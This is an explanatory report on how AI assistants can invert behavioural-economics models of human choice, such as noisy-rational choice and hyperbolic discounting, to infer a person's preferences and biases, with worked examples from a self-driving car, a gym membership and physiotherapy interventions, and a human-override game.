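# Using behavioural-economics models to infer how a person decides, in multi-agent reinforcement learning for human-AI collaboration

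## What it means to use a model of human choice in reverse

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-makers share one environment, and one of them may be a person. Behavioural economics studies how people actually choose, which often differs from how an ideal chooser would, and since the 1970s economists and psychologists have turned many of its findings into equations. An AI assistant can use those equations to predict what someone with known tastes and weaknesses will do next. It can also use them in reverse, to estimate someone's tastes and weaknesses from what they did, and then plan its help around that estimate. Mustafa Mert Çelikok argued for this approach in a doctoral thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning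 for AI Assistants* (2023).

In practice, the assistant has to act after seeing very little of the person's behaviour. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a self-driving car in a small town with a vegan restaurant, a noodle café and two doughnut shops. Suppose the passenger has touched the controls twice, each time steering towards a street with a doughnut shop on it. They may want a doughnut, or they may want the vegan restaurant and wrongly think this is the quickest way there. Or they may want the vegan restaurant and know the way, but be about to give in to temptation. The car should respond differently in each case, and it has to choose during the trip, before it can observe many more of the passenger's decisions.

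### The terms, on one car trip

Researchers describe a drive to a restaurant as a sequence of steps. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as the car's position and which restaurants are open. An *action* is a move available in that state, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number that scores a step, such as minus 1 for each block driven or plus 10 for reaching the right restaurant. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state.

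Most agents also apply *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With the usual exponential form and a factor of 0.9 per step (one block), a lunch worth 10 that is three blocks away counts for about 7.3 now. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. At a junction where left has a Q of 6 and right has a Q of 5, turning right is a mistake that lowers the expected discounted reward by 1.

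Often the car cannot see the whole state, so it works with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.5 that the vegan restaurant is open. It then sees lights in the window, which are on 90% of the time when the restaurant is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. The probability that the restaurant is open rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A step-by-step decision problem with a partly hidden state is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy in a POMDP chooses actions based on the belief.

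The passenger also makes decisions, so the trip is a *Markov game*, in which each player has their own reward and what happens next depends on both players' actions. Researchers do not agree on what counts as solving a game. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, but it can be a poor guide for an assistant. *Model-Based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for AI Assistants* approaches the game from one player's perspective, here the car's. If the car can predict how the passenger behaves, it can treat the passenger as part of its environment, and the game reduces to a POMDP. Its solution is the car's *best response*, the policy that does best against a partner who behaves as predicted.

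Çelikok and colleagues build this by enlarging the state. Besides the streets, it now holds the passenger's internal state I (what they currently believe, for example), with one rule for how I changes and another for the actions it produces. The car's reward for action a becomes an average over what the passenger might do:

R(s, I, a) = Σ P(h | I) × R(s, a, h), summed over the passenger's possible actions h.

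The prediction is uncertain, and *Bayes-adaptive planning* includes that uncertainty in the state too. In the simplest version, the car counts the passenger's acceptances and refusals. If the passenger has accepted three detours and refused one, the predicted chance of acceptance is 3/4, and another refusal would lower it to 3/5. Because the counts are part of the state, the planner can account for how proposing a short detour now would change them, and it weighs what it would learn against the extra blocks. One common algorithm draws a candidate passenger from the current belief and simulates the rest of the trip with that candidate. It repeats this many times, then compares the average scores of the possible first moves.

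The resulting policy is optimal only relative to the car's starting belief. If that belief is badly wrong, the car plans optimally for someone unlike the person in it. Under partial observability, even unlimited data may not lead the car to the true probabilities.

### Running the model backwards

A forward model takes a person's preferences, beliefs and limits and returns the probability of each thing they might do. Bayes' rule turns it around. Write θ for everything unknown about the person. After they take action a in state s,

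P(θ | a, s) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ, s).

The assistant's updated belief about the person (the posterior) is proportional to its earlier belief (the prior) times the probability the forward model gives to the action the person took. Only the forward model describes how people choose, so any flaw in it directly affects the conclusions about the person.

At a junction, left leads to vegan food and right to noodles. The car starts by giving even odds to two kinds of passenger: a vegan-lover, for whom left is worth 1 more than right, and a noodle-lover, for whom right is worth 1 more than left. Suppose people pick the better of two options with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference)), where β is a "rationality coefficient", and let β be 1. The vegan-lover then turns left with probability 0.73 and the noodle-lover with probability 0.27. One left turn raises the probability that the passenger is a vegan-lover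 from 0.50 to 0.73. A second raises it to 0.88, because 0.73² / (0.73² + 0.27²) = 0.88. A left followed by a right would return it to 0.50. If the car had assumed a β of 3, the same single left turn would have raised the probability to 0.95, so the inference here depends as much on how reliably people are assumed to act on their tastes as on their behaviour.

Real assistants need a θ with more parts, covering the person's tastes, their beliefs about the world and perhaps the strength of a bias. The rule stays the same but needs more computation. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski (2023), in *Modeling needs user modeling*, point out that if the forward model describes someone who plans T steps ahead, the assistant must solve a T-step planning problem every time it evaluates the likelihood of one action under one candidate θ.

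In this report, "inverse model" has its engineering sense: an AI takes a forward model of a person and uses it backwards, to infer preferences, beliefs and limits from what the person did. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review written for robotics engineers, apply the term largely to the models that people use to reason about one another. For example, someone sees a colleague head down the street at noon and concludes that the colleague wants a burger and believes there is a burger place that way. Experiments with adults, children and infants are consistent with the idea that people making such guesses assume others roughly maximise utility.

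### The usual default, and the error it cannot represent

The choice rule in the junction example is the two-option case of *noisy-rational choice*, or Boltzmann rationality. With any number of options,

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summed over all available actions b.

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) recounts how this formula became standard. Early work on recovering goals from behaviour assumed perfect demonstrators. Several groups with different motives then converged on the formula, which tolerates mistakes and needs only one extra number. It also handles many kinds of evidence in the same way, because giving a demonstration, comparing two options and pressing a stop button can all be treated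 as choices from a set of options. Many researchers simply set β to 1.

The formula is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that tunes chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats every departure from a person's real preferences as uniform noise, when many departures are biases that push in a consistent direction. They keep the formula but lower β for any judgement that a language model flags as possibly biased. They tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, using simulated judgements of which three in four were biased by default, and the tuned models favoured the biased answers less often. The method is useful for training a chatbot on thousands of judgements, but it helps less in the car,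 where there are only two actions and both might have to be discarded as suspect.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) has the clearest example of what goes wrong. A commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, and the goal is known to be getting to the office. For four days the commuter takes A. On the fifth morning the noisy-rational model still predicts B with high confidence, because it treats each choice as a fresh draw that depends only on the present state. For example, with only two routes, B better by 2 and β equal to 1, the model gives A a probability of 0.12 each day. Four days of A in a row should then happen about once in 5,000 tries, yet even after they happen, the model still gives A a probability of 0.12 on day five. If the reward is unknown, the prediction can change, but only through the inference that the commuter likes A.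 The model cannot represent a commuter who wants the short route and repeatedly fails to take it.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested several models of human choice on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, by using each model to predict the players' next moves. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted no better than chance. Their alternative assumes that a person picks a whole policy at random once, with better policies exponentially more likely, and then sticks to it, so past habits predict future ones. It did nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games, and it adapted to each player within a session of under three minutes. But it doesn't explain the habits it predicts. It can forecast that the commuter will take A again, but not whether they have forgotten about B or dislike the hill on it, and an assistant should have that information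 before offering advice.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examines how much assuming the wrong model of a person's choices impairs inference about what that person wants. The study used only simulated people, because a real person's true rewards are unknown and so can't be used to check the inferred ones. It altered one component of an ideal planner at a time, such as its discounting or its estimate of the odds, and measured how well an observer could recover the rewards from the planner's behaviour. An observer who treated these biased planners as noisy-rational sometimes did worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. For example, when a short-sighted simulated person walks to a small nearby prize, the observer concludes that the distant prize cannot be worth much more, when in fact the person never looked that far ahead.

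Two other findings from the same simulations are more encouraging. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did comfortably better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Biased behaviour can also reveal more about a person's preferences than ideal behaviour does. In a driving task with four possible sets of preferences, a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on their preferences, and an observer who knew about the short horizon gained about half the information needed to tell the four apart.

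Ghosal and colleagues instead keep the noisy-rational model of choice and test how well it works when β is fitted to the person. They first have the person act on a known reward, then choose the β that best explains the person's behaviour. With simulated people who were short-sighted, or who cared only about peak moments, the fitted β gave better estimates of preferences than the default of 1. It gave no improvement with simulated optimists, and overall it often did much worse than an observer who knew the true bias. They also ran a very small test with seven real people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β helped when the system learned from these demonstrations, but made little difference when it learned from comparisons, which people found easy.

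Their result looks more favourable to the default than Chan and colleagues' does, probably in part because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives to that mistake under the person's true preferences shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. An observer who overestimates people's reliability therefore reads every mistake as a sign of a strong preference. Guessing too low is safer but slows learning, which is especially harmful when an assistant has only two observations.

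### Models that say why people fall short

A better model than noise has to come from a theory of how people choose. Ho and Griffiths judge such theories by whether they apply in new situations and whether they predict accurately. They describe a field that has tended to improve on one standard by doing worse on the other. In expected utility theory, people weigh each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. The theory applies everywhere, but it is false as a description of people, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. Later research produced a long list of shortcuts and biases, each accurate in its own setting, with little guidance on which will dominate in a new one. Some findings did become general formulas, and the best known is prospect theory, which models how people distort the values and probabilities in a risky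 choice.

Computational rationality aims to regain generality by assuming that people choose as well as they can, given their limited time, memory and attention and their own picture of the world. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, give the example of someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several pointless places. The search looks irrational, but if the person has forgotten where they last used the phone, it may be a sensible response to a mistaken belief. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations of AI decisions, goes further, treating departures from the ideal as adaptive trade-offs "rather than biases or errors". That claim is too strong for the passenger who eats the doughnut and regrets it. As a modelling strategy, though, computational rationality has an advantage over a list of biases because it yields predictions for situations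 that nobody has tested.

In an example from Ho and Griffiths, people chose among three snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and they looked longer at the snacks they valued more. Suppose each moment of looking provides one noisy sample of how good a snack is, and looking takes effort. Deciding where to look next is then a sequential decision problem, and the optimal solution is also to look longer at the better snacks, because those are the ones that matter for the final choice.

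Noisy-rational choice can be derived from this kind of reasoning. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a paper on AI assistance for people with limited capacity, builds on an information-theoretic version in which a person maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from a default way of acting. The solution is P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(β × value of a), where P₀ is the default and a smaller β means a larger penalty. If the default is to pick uniformly at random, this is the noisy-rational formula. The standard assumption therefore already describes a person with limited capacity, but it includes only one limit and models that limit in little detail.

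### Why the set of candidates has to be small

*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*, an outline of Çelikok's doctoral project, starts from the shortage of data an assistant faces because it must learn about its user while working with them. The assistant needs a *model space*, a set of possible people among whom it tries to identify its partner. The set must be rich enough to include someone like the real partner, but small enough that a few observations can narrow it down. Çelikok describes finding the least one can realistically assume about people to build such a set as an open problem, and proposes taking the candidates from cognitive science and behavioural economics, where researchers have already done much of the narrowing.

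If the town with the restaurants has 25 crossings with four directions at each, there are 4²⁵ fixed policies a passenger could follow, about a million billion. Seeing two turns of the wheel still leaves a vast number of them. If we assume that the passenger has one of six possible rankings of three kinds of food and one of ten levels of susceptibility to temptation, there are only 60 candidates, and two turns can rule out a good share of them. The drawback is that the real passenger may not be among the 60. Applying Bayes' rule won't reveal this, and the belief will settle on whichever wrong candidate fits best.

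Some evidence from real people supports the trade. In a 2015 competition that Ho and Griffiths describe, entrants saw results for 90 pairs of gambles, then predicted how often people would choose one gamble over another. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won. With more than 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, although a model assembled from the classic theories matched it with far less data. A car with two observations is at the low end of this range. The comparison is loose, since the contests pooled many people's answers to one-off gambles, while an assistant follows one person through a sequence of decisions.

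Çelikok applies the idea to three types of task. In the first, the AI learns what a person prefers from their feedback. The model allows for a person who answers according to taste, plans ahead and answers to steer the AI, or does some of both. In the second, the AI teaches the person conceptual knowledge, so it has to track what they have understood so far. In the third, the AI infers a person's limits and biases to help them make better decisions, while the person keeps the authority to override it. Simulated people did better with the AI's help in all three tasks. Only the first was also tested with real people, in a user study whose results agreed with the simulations. For the third, the thesis adds a theoretical result on the limits of assistance when the human and the AI disagree.

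Inference is also hardest for the third type, because someone who prefers doughnuts and someone who gives in to the temptation of them can take the same turn at the same junction. In their 2023 article on user modelling, Çelikok and colleagues accept that an observer cannot in general infer both a person's goals and their limits, and they look to informative priors and carefully designed families of models to supply the missing information.

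## Inferring what someone wants when they give in to temptation

The passenger who sets out for a vegan lunch and comes back with a doughnut is not choosing at random, because the doughnut becomes more tempting as the passenger nears the shop. Behavioural economists have a formula for this increase in temptation. An assistant that uses the formula as its forward model can consider temptation as one possible explanation of the passenger's behaviour.

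### Why plans come apart

A discount function d(t) gives the weight of a reward t steps away. Exponential discounting sets d(t) = γ^t. On the car trip, the discount factor γ was 0.9, so each extra step of waiting took 10% off a reward's value, however far away the reward was. Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the first step of waiting halves the reward's value, while the thirty-first takes off only about 3%.

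Suppose someone who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 1 per day, can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 feels like $55, so they take the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so they would rather wait the extra day. When day 30 arrives, they again face a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and they switch to the $100, which is called a *preference reversal*.

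An exponential discounter never reverses their preference like this, because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies both values by γ^30 and keeps their order the same. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, recall from earlier work in economics that no other kind of discounting has this property. Preferences stay stable only if each extra step of waiting reduces a payment's value by the same fraction, which is what makes discounting exponential. People do reverse their preferences in experiments, which is the main reason behavioural scientists favour the hyperbolic curve.

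Some researchers argue that hyperbolic discounting is sensible. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) builds on a version of this argument in which a promised reward might vanish at any time, at a constant rate that the person doesn't know. Averaging over the possible rates can give a hyperbolic curve, because a reward still there after a month was probably never at much risk. This explains patience about distant rewards, but not the change of mind on day 30. By then the person has a month's evidence that the risk is low, so $110 tomorrow should be worth about $107 to them, and they should still wait.

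Skalse and Abate illustrate the reversal with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits has a reward of 30, each one step after the last. Going home is worth 0 and ends the story. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the values are:

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying the membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |
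| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Go home at once | 0 | not available |

At the start, the person prefers the full plan, but after buying the membership they prefer to go home. With exponential discounting, the full plan is worth starting only if γ is above about 0.59, and exercising after the purchase is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.53. An exponential discounter who finds the membership worth buying will therefore always use it.

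### Whether the person sees it coming

Hyperbolic discounters with the same tastes and the same k can behave differently at the gym, depending on what they expect of themselves. A *naive* person assumes that their future self will follow today's plan, so they buy the membership but then go home without exercising, which is the worst of the three outcomes. A *sophisticated* person knows that they would skip the exercise, so they save the money and go home at once. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin made this distinction influential in the 1990s. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who buys the membership and exercises because they stick to the original plan whatever they later feel.

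The sophisticated person does not get fit either, and looks to an observer like someone with no interest in fitness. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't always reveal that they plan ahead. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) includes a two-period example in which a naive and a sophisticated person make the same poor choice for different reasons.

The difference is easier to see when the sophisticated person has a way to avoid temptation. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes two people, Alice and Beth, walking through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Both would rather eat at the café. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route there but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer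 route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

Some made-up numbers show why. Let a doughnut be worth 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, when the regret sets in, and let the café be worth nothing on arrival and 12 one step later. The doughnut shop is four steps away, the café is two steps beyond it, and the long way round to the café takes eight steps. With k = 1, the view from the start is:

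- doughnut: 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33
- café by the short route: 12/8 = 1.5
- café by the long route: 12/10 = 1.2

Alice picks the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 to her and the café 12/4 = 3, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same. To her, the short route leads to a doughnut worth 0.33, so she takes the long route, worth 1.2. If there were no long route, Beth would head straight for the nearer doughnut shop, unless she valued the café enough to be sure of walking past the doughnuts.

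### Working out tastes and weaknesses together

Evans and colleagues turned this into a forward model by adding a delay t to the noisy-rational formula:

P(a | s, t) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, t))

EU(s, a, t) = U(s, a)/(1 + kt) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, t + 1)

U is the person's true, undiscounted reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The person always acts with t = 0. Naive and sophisticated planners differ only in how they predict a′. A naive planner uses the choice rule with delay t + 1, as though their future self will still measure delays from today. A sophisticated planner resets the delay to 0, which is how their future self will really choose.

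Evans and colleagues inferred five unknowns from the person's route: how much the person values each restaurant, what they believe about which places are open, k, β, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or non-discounting. Each continuous quantity had a uniform prior over a limited range. The program then computed the probability of every combination on a grid of values, given the route.

If Alice knows the town and the two doughnut shops are identical, her route fits neither a doughnut-lover, who would have gone to the nearer shop, nor a café-lover who follows her plans. The program was left with two explanations, that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her route is that she wanted noodles and found out too late.

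In a third example, the same person made three trips and chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model without temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise.

Alice and Beth are inventions, so nobody can check what they really wanted. Evans and colleagues instead compared the program with real people who saw the same routes:

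- In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then rated four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, with no earlier trips to go on. One wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight". But people more often mentioned a false belief or a simple preference, such as liking the second doughnut shop better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits the routes only if the values of the two meals fall within a narrow range.
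- In the third, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% judged that the person preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points either way.

The second experiment is the most convincing, because the judges came up with the explanations themselves and the program's top three matched theirs. The third is weaker than it looks, since a margin of 7 points allows for an even split, but it does count against the view that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. All three experiments test whether the program's inferences about others match people's, and people may be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for later work.

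### Two passengers with the same behaviour

The program's conclusions depended partly on its priors, so it is unclear how much an assistant could learn from behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that try to infer preferences from sequences of choices. In both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the standard methods assume that people discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate analysed the problem without that assumption.

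They begin with three behavioural models, one each for naive, sophisticated and resolute people. Each keeps the noisy-rational formula but changes what Q means. For a naive person, Q is the value of taking an action and then following the plan that looks best now. For a sophisticated person, Q is the value of an action followed by what they will really do later, which one can calculate by working backwards from the end of the task. For a resolute person, Q also depends on how much time has passed, because they keep discounting from the moment they started.

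Two passengers at a junction, both with k = 1 and β = 1, can have a doughnut immediately or a vegan lunch three steps later. Passenger A values the doughnut at 2 and the lunch at 4, while passenger B values them at 1 and 0. Three steps of hyperbolic discounting divide a reward by 4, so A compares 2 with 1, and B compares 1 with 0. The difference is 1 in both cases, so both choose the doughnut with probability 0.73, and the car cannot tell them apart however many times it watches them choose at this junction. If they discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9, the lunch would be worth 4 × 0.73 = 2.9 to A, so A should have the lunch and B should have the doughnut. The car ought to help A avoid the doughnut shop, perhaps with a detour, and take B to it.

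This is also how the proof works. Take any reward function, add an amount x to an option that pays immediately, and add x/d(t) to an alternative that pays t steps later. For a person with discount function d, both options have become better by exactly x. Noisy-rational choice depends only on the differences between options, so the person's behaviour stays the same. Under exponential discounting, the later option has gained x × γ^t/d(t) instead. Unless γ^t happens to equal d(t), the two gains differ, and a large enough x, positive or negative, changes which option is best. (Passenger B is passenger A with x = −1.)

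The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions that always end within a fixed number of steps, where at least one choice affects which state comes next before the end. The observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, as well as d, β and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or resolute. Even so, for every reward function there is another that produces identical behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The exception is when γ equals d(1), the person's own discount for a single step, but even then some tasks have the problem if the rest of the person's discounting is not exponential.

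The same ambiguity arises when someone discounts exponentially with a discount factor of 0.5 and the assistant plans for them with 0.9, because it comes from the gap between how the person and the assistant weigh the future. If the person discounts hyperbolically, an assistant that discounts exponentially cannot avoid this gap, since no exponential curve matches theirs. The ambiguity matters if the assistant is meant to help the person do better than they do now, but not if it only has to predict the same person in the same task, where all the candidate rewards give the same predictions.

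A car could tell passengers A and B apart if it also saw them commit to a choice in advance. Ten steps before the junction, A would choose the lunch (4/14 against 2/11), while B would still choose the doughnut. The theorem guarantees that some other pair of reward functions would still be indistinguishable. But Skalse and Abate's general method for building such a pair adds a reward for entering a particular state and a matching penalty for leaving it, as if the passenger loved turning into one street and hated driving out of it. An assistant can rule out such pairs by assuming that people care about meals and not about streets, which is reasonable, although the passenger's choices can't confirm it.

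In practice the assistant doesn't know the person's discounting either. Schultheis and colleagues show that it can be inferred when the rewards are known. Their method uses the times at which a person switches from one action to another. They tested it only on simulated people, in one task about saving money and another about moving along a line, and the best fit was close to the true discount curve.

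Inference is much harder when the rewards are also unknown. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2019) considers someone who has to finish a task, such as a tax return, by a deadline. It uses *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting, a simplification popular in economics that discounts exponentially but multiplies all future rewards by a present-bias factor. A factor of 1 means no bias, and 0.7 means a fairly strong one. The observer knows the exact chance that the person finishes on each day, but not how unpleasant the task would be that day. Someone who delays may be procrastinating, or may be hoping for an easier day tomorrow.

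Heidhues and Strack prove that if the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, the pattern of finishing times fits any present-bias factor, given a suitable distribution of daily costs. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive people. In one of their calculations, an analyst knew the average cost, how much it varied and the person's long-run discount factor, but assumed the wrong family of cost distributions. The analyst estimated a present-bias factor between 0.56 and 0.82, although the person had no present bias.

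Asking people what they would pay to get out of the task adds useful information. In the same example, five days of answers were too few to estimate the bias, but twenty were enough if the long-run discount factor was known. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) instead assumes that some features of a situation affect what happens later without affecting how the person feels now. For sophisticated people, this leaves a limited number of possible discount functions. The method doesn't readily extend to naive people, so it would be of little use with Alice.

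### Helping someone weigh the future differently

An assistant can avoid part of this problem if the person tells it their goal. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks such as physiotherapy, which take weeks of effort before they bring results. The patient has already said they want their shoulder to recover, but the assistant still has to work out why they keep skipping their exercises and what would help.

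Before each session, the assistant can do nothing, make the exercise less of a burden, or raise the patient's discount factor for that session. It might reduce the burden with a badge or a small payment. It might raise the discount factor by asking the patient to imagine a future event as if it were happening now, which psychologists call episodic future thinking.

Their model of the patient, a *chainworld*, is deliberately small. The states form a line from no progress to full recovery, with one further state for giving up. In each state the patient either exercises, which has a cost and may move them forward, or skips, which risks losing progress or dropping out. About ten numbers describe a patient, including the cost of a session, the value of recovery and the discount factor. If every session brings progress, the value of carrying on from m sessions away is

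γ^m × (value of recovery) − (cost of a session) × (1 − γ^m)/(1 − γ).

Suppose recovery is worth 10, each session costs 1, giving up is worth 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.5. Two sessions from recovery, carrying on is worth 1, so the patient exercises unprompted. Three sessions away, it is worth −0.5, so they skip. If the assistant raises γ to 0.8, the patient will exercise from as far as four sessions away. If it cuts the cost to 0.6 instead, they will exercise from as far as three sessions away. From five sessions away, neither intervention is enough on its own.

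Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for the assistant is always to do nothing while the patient is too far away to help, intervene in the middle stretch, and leave them alone near the end. Any of these stretches may be empty, and the assistant starts later if interventions carry a high penalty. They also prove a more useful converse, that if the best plan for helping a patient has these three stretches, some chainworld leads to exactly the same plan, however complicated the patient really is. The model therefore doesn't have to be right about the patient's mind as long as it leads to the right plan for when to intervene, which is much easier to achieve than recovering the patient's true reward function.

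They tested the method on 200 simulated patients, with 15 episodes each. The assistant generated many random sets of patient parameters, kept the set that best explained the behaviour so far, and planned its interventions for a patient with those parameters. When the simulated patients really were chainworlds, it needed fewer episodes than any rival method to match an assistant that knew the patient's parameters. Standard trial-and-error learning with no model of the patient needed at least 100 episodes to do better than random interventions. These results leave out patients whom even a perfectly informed assistant could not have helped.

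The researchers then made the patients differ from the model in 12 ways. When the differences were small, the chainworld assistant had the best score by the sixth episode in 9 of the 12 tests. For example, when a patient's discount factor varied slightly from step to step, the assistant scored −7.8 and its best rival scored −15.8. Scores are mostly negative because the assistant loses 50 points when a patient gives up. When the discount factor varied a lot, the advantage almost disappeared, at −20.7 against −21.2. The assistant did worse than its best rival when it misjudged how far the patient was from the goal, even if the error was small.

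How fast this is in practice depends on what counts as an episode. In the simulations, an episode lasts until the patient recovers or gives up, so six episodes of physiotherapy would mean six courses of treatment. For an app with weekly targets, six episodes could mean six weeks. *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* (Nofshin, 2024) estimates that such assistants get tens to hundreds of interactions with each person, whereas comparable methods in robotics use thousands.

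The chainworld patient discounts exponentially, which makes them impatient but consistent, so they would never buy a gym membership and then fail to use it. Nofshin notes that hyperbolic discounting would require changing the underlying mathematics, and that a patient who neglects the future can behave like one who sees little value in recovery. An assistant that intervenes has some advantage over one that only watches, because these two patients may respond differently to the same prompt. But the assistant still relies on the patient's stated goal, and Nofshin and colleagues say that such a system should serve only people who already have a long-term goal and must not change that goal.

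Their patients, like Alice and Beth, never learn from experience, whereas someone who has paid for three unused gym memberships may well hesitate to buy a fourth. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model a person who starts out choosing badly and improves with experience. They prove that an observer can recover the person's rewards to a guaranteed accuracy for some kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible for other combinations of learner and method.

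No real patients took part in the chainworld experiments, and Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have not verified the model. Nofshin planned a first test with real people using a flashcard app, which would be judged by whether users met their weekly goal for study sessions.

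## An AI that proposes actions a person can override

The assistant in the physiotherapy simulations could encourage a patient, but only the patient could do the exercises. A self-driving car does the driving, and the passenger influences it mainly by taking the controls. Çelikok and colleagues studied this arrangement in their 2022 paper, which is also the source of the example about the town with two doughnut shops. They call the pair a *centaur*, a decision-maker that is half human and half AI. They wanted the AI to improve the passenger's decisions without taking away any options. Earlier methods for helping people who give in to temptation had removed options, which in the car would mean refusing to stop for doughnuts.

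### The override game

At each step, the AI proposes an action. The person sees this proposal, but not the AI's plans for later steps, and either allows it or replaces it with an action of their own. Replacing it has an *override cost*, c, which stands for the effort or annoyance of taking over. Without this cost, the person would override every proposal they disagreed with, however slightly, and the AI could never change what happens. The AI must choose its proposal before it knows how the person will respond.

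The AI's designers can also attach a penalty or a reward to each override. A penalty makes sense for a car, because passengers shouldn't have to keep grabbing the wheel. Çelikok and colleagues suggest a reward for an autopilot, because designers might want the machine to trigger an override safely when the pilot's attention is drifting.

Only one action controls the car at each step, but the person and the AI may see the drive differently. Each has a *subjective task model*, which consists of their own version of the POMDP and a rule for adding up rewards over time. The correct version is the objective task model, which even the AI's designer may not know.

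On the doughnut trip, the passenger and the car have the same map and attach the same value to every meal. They differ only in how they discount future rewards, the passenger hyperbolically and the car exponentially. In other tasks, the two might discount alike but disagree about how often a manoeuvre fails. The car doesn't have to infer the passenger's tastes, because the passenger has asked it to drive to the nearest vegan restaurant. The set-up therefore assumes that stopping for a doughnut is a lapse rather than a change of mind.

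### When the person takes over

A person deciding whether to override the AI has to guess what it will do afterwards. That depends on what the AI predicts about the person, which depends on what the person predicts about the AI, and so on. To end this regress, Çelikok and colleagues make the simplifying assumption that the person is *machine-optimistic*, meaning that they expect the AI to agree with them from the next step on and so expect never to have to override it again. The researchers cite psychological research on people's optimism about the future in general, which is weaker evidence for this assumption than a study of what people expect from machines.

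From this assumption, we can derive when the person will override. Let Q(a) be the value the person currently assigns to taking action a and then following their own best plan. Let a* be the action they would choose themselves, and let V = Q(a*).

- If they allow the AI's proposal a, they expect their own plan to resume at the next step, so allowing it is worth Q(a).
- If they replace it with another action b, they get Q(b) − c. The cost is the same for every b, so the best replacement is a*, which is worth V − c.

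They override when V − c is greater than Q(a), or in other words when

V − Q(a) > c.

The left-hand side is the loss from the AI's action, as the person judges it. The person overrides exactly when this loss exceeds the override cost. If they are unsure of the current state, they average the values and the cost over their belief about it.

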